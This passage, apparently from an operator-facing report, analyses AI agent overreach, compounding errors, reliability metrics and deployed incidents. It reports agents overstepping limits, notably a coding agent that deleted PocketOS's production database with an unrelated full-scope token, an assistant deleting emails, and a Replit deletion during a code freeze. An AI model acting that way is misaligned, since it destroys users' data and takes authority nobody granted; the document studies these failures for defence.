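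Agents' rankings don't stay the same from one study to another either. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had the lowest rates in *Overeager Coding Agents*, which Qu and colleagues attributed to its practice of asking before it continues. They had switched off the permission checks in the other products. Yet in SNARE, OpenHands with GLM-5 had the highest rate of any agent-model pair. The reversal could be due to the different underlying models, the pressure SNARE added to the prompts, or its stricter counting rule. An operator can learn more from comparisons within a single study, where the researchers changed one condition and kept the rest the same.

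### Causes with experimental support

Vague instructions are the cause with the best evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models precise, moderate and vague versions of the same requests. All versions of a request needed the same minimum set of tools. The models called almost exactly the necessary tools when the wording was precise, and 2.7 times as many when it was vague. Half of all unnecessary calls explored data closely related to the request. Li and colleagues compared different sets of requests and found a similar gap. Models failed on 3 to 17 percent of clearly worded requests and on 75 to 87 percent of those whose wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed.

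Telling an agent what it is allowed to do can help, though the size of the effect varies. Qu and colleagues took 76 scenarios and removed the paragraph setting out what the agent was allowed to do. The failure rate for Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 rose from 0 to 17.1 percent. When they also varied the wording, the files and other features, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Not all models obey such limits. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against altering protected files, two of their three models complied every time, but Kimi K3 did not.

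A question can also leave unclear whether the user wants anything done. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, the user asked why a program continued silently after a failure instead of reporting it. Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files. Lim and Neo's measure is strict because it includes edits to comments and documentation. A human checker who ignored such edits disagreed with the automatic grader on three of ten sessions.

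Agents also overreach more when tools have wide defaults. In a second test, with 1,543 requests, Li and colleagues assigned models a skill and asked them to choose tools for it. Models failed on 75 to 98 percent of requests where the broader tool required fewer arguments, compared with 5 to 51 percent where the right choice was straightforward. The test counted any tool outside the minimum set as a failure, so these percentages include harmless choices. Broad requests are also shorter in SQL, where an asterisk can replace a list of columns and a query can leave out the conditions that would limit its rows.

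Broad permissions have a similar effect, at least when the model can see them. Zhang and colleagues put a list of permitted tools in the prompt. When the list held exactly the necessary tools, the excess disappeared. When they added unnecessary ones, models used more of them, roughly in proportion to the number added, and completed no more of the task. No comparable experiment here covers a credential that allows more than the prompt mentions, but such a credential increases the possible damage. Broad access is also common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered either every command or a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything.

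Failed attempts also lead agents to choose more powerful tools. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The researchers suggest that repeated errors make the model less certain that narrow tools will work. Some of these switches were arguably reasonable, because an agent that has just seen two narrow tools fail can't know that the third would have been sufficient.

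### Causes that are still conjecture

Training may also encourage overreach. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards attempts that reach a goal. If the reward depends only on reaching the goal, a narrow query and an unfiltered one that both reach it get the same reward. If unfiltered queries succeed slightly more often, perhaps because they still work when the model gets a date wrong, training will favour them. Lim and Neo report Moonshot AI's speculation that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 excessively proactive, but nobody in these studies compared otherwise identical models with and without such training.

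The evidence that training can reduce overreach is better. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 synthetic tasks with a reward that fell when the model used more authority than the task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent in the best of three training runs. Yang and colleagues reduced overreach in Qwen3-8B from 64.9 to 27 percent with a similar method. General safety training made another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but its rate of choosing unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

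A related conjecture is that taking too much costs the agent nothing it can detect. Zhang and colleagues express this as a decision rule. Let *q* be the chance that the task needs a certain item, *m* the cost of missing a necessary item, and *e* the cost of fetching an unnecessary one. Leaving the item out costs *qm* on average, and fetching it costs (1 − *q*)*e*. Fetching is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

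*q* > *e* / (*e* + *m*).

If missing a needed item is nine times as bad as fetching an unnecessary one, the threshold is a 10 percent chance that the item will be needed. An agent following the rule would fetch the delivery address if there were a 15 percent chance that the customer would ask about it. If fetching unnecessary items does no harm, the threshold is zero, and the agent would fetch anything that might help.

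The rule fits several observations. Agents overreach more on vague requests, which make more items look possibly relevant. Overreach also grew as the number of available tools increased from 4 to 24, then levelled off, as it would if the additional tools were less and less relevant. DeepSeek-v3 fetched the least excess but also missed the largest number of necessary tools. However, Zhang and colleagues present the rule as an interpretation and don't claim that models calculate anything like it. A model that imitates thorough work from its training data might behave the same way.

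### A random slip or a learned tendency

Overreach seems to depend much less on random sampling than the swapped digits in the refund case did. Zhang and colleagues ran identical tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 and found no significant difference in overreach. Li and colleagues obtained their high failure rates at temperature 0. Different models also tended to make the same unnecessary calls. The sets of excess tools overlapped by 76 percent for an average pair of models, which would be unlikely if the calls were independent random errors.

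A learned tendency can still appear unpredictably, because requests vary and a model may give the broad and narrow actions similar probabilities. Lim and Neo continued each session only once per model and situation, so Kimi K3's 31 failures in 100 could come from 31 sessions that trigger the behaviour every time, or from 100 sessions that each trigger it about a third of the time. Replaying the same inputs several times would distinguish these two cases.

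Whether an error is an occasional slip or a habit affects the choice of remedy. Suppose an operator runs the model three times and executes the majority's choice. If the model gets a customer number wrong in 1.5 percent of independent runs, a wrong number wins the vote at most 0.07 percent of the time. But if the model chooses an unfiltered query in 80 percent of runs, that query wins 90 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect, making occasional slips rarer and habits more frequent.

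To correct a habit, the operator has to change the wording, tools, permissions or training. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model review its own plan before acting. Asking it only to justify each planned call raised its exposure of unnecessary personal data by 9 percent. Asking it to remove calls that the request didn't support reduced the exposure by 36 percent, though the model also dropped a few necessary calls.

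### Comparing each action with the minimum

An operator can test for excess by comparing an action with the least that would have sufficed, in four respects: rows, fields, targets and permissions. The procedure is as follows:

1. For a sample of tasks, write down the minimum in each respect before looking at what the agent did.
2. Take from the logs what the agent read or changed, and which permissions it used or requested.
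3. Subtract the minimum item by item. Whatever remains is excess.
4. Run the narrow version on a copy of the data, to confirm that it completes the task.

Four of the cases above give these results:

| Case | Respect | Minimum | Used or requested | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, no row filter | Rows | 3 | 1,200,000 | 1,199,997 |
| Orders, all columns | Fields | 4 | 30 | 26 |
| "Clean up old branches" | Targets | Old local branches | Remote branches that fit a pattern | All the remote branches |
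| Read-only billing access | Permissions | Reading billing data | Full control of the account | Everything except reading billing data |

The subtraction has to compare individual items as well as totals. If the agent fetches three orders that belong to customer 4817, it has read the right number of rows but the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that their own measure, the number of tools called divided by the number necessary, can equal 1 when the agent has called the wrong tool.

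Actions other than database queries may need further categories. Tu and Tu score each action from 0 to 1 in six categories: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting effects. For each category, they take the highest score in the run and subtract the level the task needs, counting negative results as zero. They include blocked attempts so that a filter doesn't hide an agent's tendency to overreach. Because the method keeps only the highest score, a hundred over-broad reads can score the same as one, so an operator should also count the calls.

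The minimum data a task needs is often open to dispute. "Recent orders" could mean the past 30 days or the last ten orders, and the narrow query leaves out the items bought, which many customers would expect to see. An agent that doesn't know the column names has to look them up first, even though that read looks unnecessary in hindsight. Company policy may also require a date of birth to verify the customer's identity.

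People disagree most about these cases when the request is vague. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators about 340 calls that exceeded the literal minimum. The annotators considered 93 percent of the calls unwanted and none wanted when the request was precise, compared with 64 percent unwanted and 16 percent wanted when it was vague. An operator can allow for this by setting two limits for each task, the strict minimum and the widest scope a reasonable user would accept, and reporting a failure rate for each. For the orders request, the wider limit might add product names and delivery dates, but neither limit would include the fraud score or another customer's orders.

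## How small error rates add up over steps and traffic

The causes described so far act on one call at a time, but a task in the example service takes 20 calls, and a long coding task may take hundreds. If one mistake is enough to spoil a task, a low error rate per call can still lead to a high failure rate per task.

### From one step to a whole task

Write *e* for the chance that a step goes wrong. The earlier formula for a day's calls also gives the chance that a task of *n* steps contains no mistake:

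(1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Steps done correctly | 20-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% |

When *n* times *e* is small, the chance of failure is close to *ne*.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. The longest task that an agent completes with probability *s* has about

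*H* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*)

steps. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps can complete 69 steps with 50 percent probability, 22 steps with 80 percent probability and a single step with 99 percent probability. If its error rate falls to 0.1 percent, all three lengths grow tenfold. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes much longer tasks possible.

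The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that the error rate stays the same throughout the task, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

### Repaired mistakes and repeated mistakes

Agents repair some of their mistakes. If a query fails because of a misspelled column name, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs 90 percent of those errors. Only 0.1 percent of steps then leave a lasting mistake, and the agent completes 98 percent of 20-step tasks instead of 82 percent. This works only for errors that the agent can notice and undo. The formula without repair still applies to errors such as paying the wrong customer or deleting a backup.

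Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns.

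To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history but also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They say it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

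Self-conditioning adds mistakes only to tasks that already contain one. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake and on 5 percent afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37 percent, because the higher rate applies only after the first mistake. But the average number of mistakes per 100-step task rises from 1 to about 2.5.

Reasoning models seem to avoid the problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate on turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting old turns helped, while asking them to check their own answers helped only partly. But an agent often has to use its earlier results. If it looked up the wrong customer on step 3, it may still refund that customer on step 12, even if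 it reasons carefully.

The same research tested how many additions a model could do in one turn and still get the total right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the error rate were constant, those results would mean one error in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps. These are 2025 models doing simple sums, so the figures don't carry over to tool calls, but they show how much models can differ on long tasks even when all would score nearly 100 percent on a short one.

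### What a higher success rate costs

The evaluation organisation METR measures how success declines on longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 percent success, as Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). At 80 percent, the horizon is just over three hours, according to a secondhand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent therefore shortens the task to about a fifth of its length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6, which means that the odds of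 success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task doubles in length. That slope also implies a reduction to about a fifth.

The individual estimates are rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

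Most operators need a success rate far above 80 percent, and Marcus points out that there are no data for 95 or 99 percent. METR explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For now, researchers can only estimate these horizons by extending a curve beyond the data, and they disagree about which curve to use.

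Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the formula for steps with minutes in their place. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds an exponent *k*:

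2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The hazard rate is constant when *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate because all the models deviated from it in the same direction.

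METR itself uses a third curve, the logistic. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours, the three give these results:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 35% |

The Weibull and the logistic give similar horizons at 50 and 80 percent but very different ones at 99 percent. The gap was even wider in the curves fitted to real models, where Ord puts the Weibull's 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one. The data can't show which curve is right, since Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. He estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.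 Fithian (2026) had 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Fithian also questions whether task length is a steady measure of difficulty. In his analysis, tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. An agent can therefore have a long horizon and still fail regularly at tasks of a few minutes. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, also quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". An agent that breaks something and then repairs it may count as successful on those tasks, but in a refund service the same mistake would still lead to a customer complaint. An operator can't work out from a published horizon how often an agent will get a two-minute refund wrong.

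A falling hazard rate improves the odds of success on long tasks, but it doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more careful as they work. METR's data compare tasks of different lengths, not the early and late minutes of one task. The same pattern could appear if each task had its own constant hazard rate and some rates were much higher than others. Tasks with high rates would cause most of the failures even when they were short, and as length increased, the remaining successes would come mostly from tasks with low rates. The average curve would therefore flatten even if the hazard rate never fell during any task.

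### Tasks that always fail and tasks that sometimes fail

Two measures show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or confined to some. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with success probability *p*, and independent runs, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. Here are three imaginary agents:

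| Agent | Average success | pass@10 | pass^10 | Chance that a retry fails after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.99% | 11% | 20% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| A third always succeed, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 67% | 33% | 83% |

A benchmark that runs each task once would rate the first two agents equally, even though retrying a failed task usually works with the first agent and never with the second. Once someone has identified the tasks that the second agent always fails, its operator could give them to a person.

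The third agent resembles a real one based on GPT-5. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, this agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, then across all these tasks, about five in six retries after a failure would also fail.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found a similar pattern in agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent called Agent S3, running GPT-5, attempted each task of the OSWorld benchmark ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of the tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36 percent (pass^10), so on about 42 percent it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. In the paper's main experiments,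 the same agent succeeded in 57.6 percent of single runs. If every task had had that chance of success, its pass^10 would have been 0.4 percent.

Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs takes some care. If a task succeeds *c* times in *n* runs, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 comes to 56/120, or 47 percent. Cubing the observed success rate of 80 percent would give 51 percent, which is too high on average.

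The researchers then changed one condition at a time and measured pass^3, in percent:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, told only that the run failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

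For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped slightly more than five blind retries. With vague instructions, an agent may choose a different reasonable interpretation on each run, and only some match what the user wanted. Removing randomness helped less reliably. Setting the temperature to zero and using arithmetic that doesn't depend on other users' requests raised pass^3 for two smaller models but lowered it for a third, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 22.2 to 16.6 percent.

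An operator would probably see smaller gains than these. The researchers wrote the clearer instructions with access to the benchmark's scoring rules, and the retries depended on knowing that a run had failed. In live use, nobody may know that until a customer complains. A retry also can't undo what the first run did. If the first run refunded the wrong customer and the second refunds the right one, the retry counts as a success, but the shop has paid twice.

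### Consistency and severity in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues, whose 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, measured consistency in a way that ignores whether the agent is any good. They ran each task five times, on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, its outcome consistency is

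(2*p* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The researchers average these scores over all tasks. An agent that fails every run therefore scores as perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

Consistency was low for all models, and the latest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents chose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Two correct actions in the wrong order can do damage, as when an agent deletes the old copy of a file before checking the new one.

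The safety score takes severity into account. A second model looks for broken rules in each run and rates the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

An agent with a high-severity violation in 1 percent of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does an agent with a low-severity violation in 4 percent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, so separate counts for each severity level are more useful to an operator.

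In those counts, the most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. But 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 runs per model. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1 percent of runs would have about a 27 percent chance of completing all 130 without one, assuming independent runs. The researchers also used only one set of agent software per benchmark and relied on a language model to identify violations. Their results are still good evidence that newer models break fewer rules.

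### Faults that affect many calls at once

A common cause can link failures in otherwise unrelated tasks. The discussion so far has treated failures as independent, except for mistakes within the same task.

Suppose a faulty release makes harmful calls a hundred times more likely, but only on 1 percent of the example service's traffic. The 990,000 unaffected calls a day still produce 9.9 harmful ones. The 10,000 affected calls, at a rate of one in 1,000, produce another 10. In general, with *p* as the normal rate, the overall rate is

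0.99 × *p* + 0.01 × 100*p* = 1.99*p*.

The fault doubles the overall rate, and half of all harmful calls now come from 1 percent of the traffic. A test on randomly chosen traffic would probably miss this, because 99 calls in 100 behave as before.

The same ten extra failures can look very different in the log:

- If one bad server in a hundred causes them, they are spread over the whole day. They may still fall on the same few users, as they did when Anthropic's routing error kept sending follow-up requests to the wrong servers.
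- If a release affects every call until somebody withdraws it 14 minutes later, they all occur within those 14 minutes, when the operator would normally expect 0.1 harmful calls.
- If the fault affects one kind of input, such as account numbers that begin with a zero, they fall on the same customers day after day.

Clusters like these are a warning sign. If failures were independent and averaged ten a day, the service would see between 4 and 17 harmful calls on about 98 percent of days, and 20 or more on only about one day in 290. Several days with 20 or more in one month would suggest a common cause or a lasting rise in the rate. A quiet month is weaker evidence of safety if the main danger is a fault that appears twice a year.

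Retries and extra agents protect against failures with a common cause much less than they seem to. Copies of an agent usually run the same model with the same instructions and tools, so an input that always makes one copy fail will make the others fail too. Using a different model may not help enough either, since different models tended to make the same unnecessary calls in OverAct.

Suppose a second agent checks every call and misses 10 percent of the harmful ones. If its misses are independent of the first agent's errors, one harmful call a day gets through instead of ten. But if half of the errors come from a mislabelled database field that misleads both agents, the checker misses all five of those and 10 percent of the other five, so 5.5 a day get through.

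Retries can create a cluster of failures. If a payment system carries out refunds but fails to confirm them, each agent gets an error and may send its refund again. A single outage can cause hundreds of duplicate refunds, even though every agent acted reasonably on the information it had.

### Better models and more traffic

Small error rates may matter less as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities that are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50 and 80 percent, which have grown at similar speeds. Violations, the kind of error that does harm, have also fallen in number in the Princeton tests.

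Other evidence is less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents may also improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real tasks completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. Low consistency and short horizons don't necessarily mean harm, because an agent can fail in many harmless ways. The drop in violations is the most relevant of these findings for an operator worried about damage, and it supports the optimists.

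But the number of harmful calls depends on use as well as on the model, and a better model invites its operator to give it more tasks and longer ones. If errors become ten times rarer, tasks can be ten times longer at the same success rate, and customers will want them. With invented growth figures, the example service might develop like this:

| Situation | Tasks per day | Calls per task | Harmful rate per call | Harmful calls per day |
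|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 50,000 | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Better model, same use | 50,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Better model, longer tasks | 50,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Better model, longer tasks, four times as many | 200,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |

In the last row, each call is a tenth as likely to cause harm, but the service does twice as much harm in total as before because it completes four times as many tasks and each task is longer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra work is worth.

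A better model also does little to reduce harm from faults in the software around it. A faulty release that makes one call in 1,000 harmful on 1 percent of current traffic adds ten harmful calls a day, regardless of how many the model normally causes. If the model causes ten a day, the fault accounts for half of all harmful calls. If the model causes one, the fault accounts for about 90 percent.

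## What failures look like in deployed agents

The arithmetic above treats all harmful calls alike, but in deployment their severity varies greatly. Most errors do no harm, as when a database rejects a misspelled column name and the agent corrects it. Fewer waste time or money, as when an agent refunds the wrong customer but staff can still recover the payment, and very few destroy something that nobody can restore.

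Failures also come in many kinds, some of which turn up only once. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents involving AI agents into classes. The largest class, prompt injection against coding agents, has 27 incidents and the next two have 21 each, but 14 classes have only one. In one case, a user had told an email assistant to suggest deletions but not make them. The assistant shortened its record of the conversation to save space, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. An operator who tests only for common failures would probably not have thought to test for this one.

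Most public reports describe severe failures. One of the best documented is the loss of a company's database in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the data.

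Two first-hand accounts exist. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, told his side about 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side after the recovery. Together they give this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match.
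2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token had the widest scope that Railway offers and gave access to everything in the account.
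5. The agent sent a single request with the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's API carried it out at once. The same deletion on Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours, and the customer could have cancelled it.
6. The volume held the production data. The backups went with it because, according to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway confirms the command, the token's scope and the immediate deletion. The evidence for what happened in staging and why the agent acted comes from Crane's account and what the agent wrote afterwards.

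The two accounts differ on three points:

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Every token has full power over the account | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | On the same volume, and so deleted with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and separate copies existed at another site |
| Data | Bookings from the last three months gone | All recovered |

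The disagreement about tokens is partly about what "narrower" means. Railway describes tokens for an account, a workspace, or a single project and environment, which limit where a token works. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production data if the volume belonged only to production. Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do, so that a key for managing domains could not delete storage. Abdelwahab doesn't mention any token restricted to one kind of operation.

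Accounts disagree about the data because they were written at different times. When Crane wrote his post, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. He had spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

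Railway recovered the data from "disaster backups", which it keeps in case a whole data centre fails. PocketOS had little reason to count on them. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. An operator who grades failures by severity would have called the PocketOS deletion irreversible on Friday and reversible on Monday, though the recovery did not undo the loss of Saturday.

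### What the agent's "confession" can prove

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane called this a confession, and many headlines repeated the word.

The agent's reply is sampled text, like everything else the model writes. By then the conversation contained the deletion and a question asking for an explanation, so an admission of guilt was a likely continuation, whether or not it described what led to the call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be careful with the details because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

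Crane says the rules quoted in the reply match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own, so the model had very probably read them. The rule against destructive actions was clearly meant to prevent deletions like this one, but it mentions only "git commands", which manage versions of code, and the agent had sent a web request to a cloud provider. The reply also quotes a rule against guessing, which the agent did break if its account is true.

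The stated motive is still a hypothesis, but PocketOS could test it by replaying the saved input against a dummy API with the volume clearly labelled "production". If the agent still deleted the volume, a mistaken belief about staging could not be the whole explanation. The model's reasoning before the call, if it was logged, would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

### Model error or missing limits

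Crane blames Cursor for relying on written rules, which the agent ignored. He blames Railway for an API with no confirmation step, tokens with too much access, and the location of the backups. He left the model's own responsibility for another article. Abdelwahab points out that the request carried a valid token and that the API treated it like a request from any other script. He thinks the agent misinterpreted its task, but he also concedes that the token had more access than the work required. Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours.

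This can reasonably be called a model error. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, it used a key created for another purpose, and a careful engineer would have stopped to ask. It is also an extreme example of an agent improvising after a failed step, as described earlier.

There is at least as strong a case for blaming the infrastructure. A single unconfirmed request could delete the live data and every recent backup that PocketOS could reach, and a mistake in an ordinary script would have done the same. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, another customer had lost a volume to the same immediate deletion.

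A company lost its bookings because the agent made the deletion call without asking and the API carried it out immediately. If the agent had asked first, the deletion would not have happened, and if the API had waited 48 hours, Crane could have cancelled it. A better model makes such calls rarer, while a delay limits the damage from every one of them, whoever sends it.

### Three cases with weaker evidence

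In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records the case as real data loss. The registry requires a source and a supporting quotation for every entry, but not independent proof.

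TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from September 2026 that is known only from one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. A developer reportedly asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 original files in less than two minutes. The stored history that could have restored them was also lost. A second TechRadar article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, puts "allegedly" in its headline. The mechanism is technically plausible, and an operator can test for it without knowing whether the story is true.

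The television case has the weakest evidence. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, wrote that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* after the production company Mastiff gave it access to its server. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* noted that the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reported that TV4's programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own. Later the same day TV4 said its investigation had found that the cause was human error at Mastiff, not AI.

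| Case | What is well established | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent's call, the deletion and the recovery | Why the agent made the call |
| Replit, July 2025 | A sourced public report of data loss | Details that only the people involved can confirm |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | A developer posted the story | Whether it happened as described |
| Television edit, October 2026 | The edit is gone and the backup failed | Whether an agent was involved at all |

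Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again. The broadcaster, TV4, commissioned the show and is therefore not a neutral investigator, but an anonymous claim that it rejects should not count as an agent failure.

### What incident collections show

Several research groups have collected such cases systematically:

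| Collection | Size | Cases without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 199 incidents, 72 with harm in real use | 62 of the 72 |
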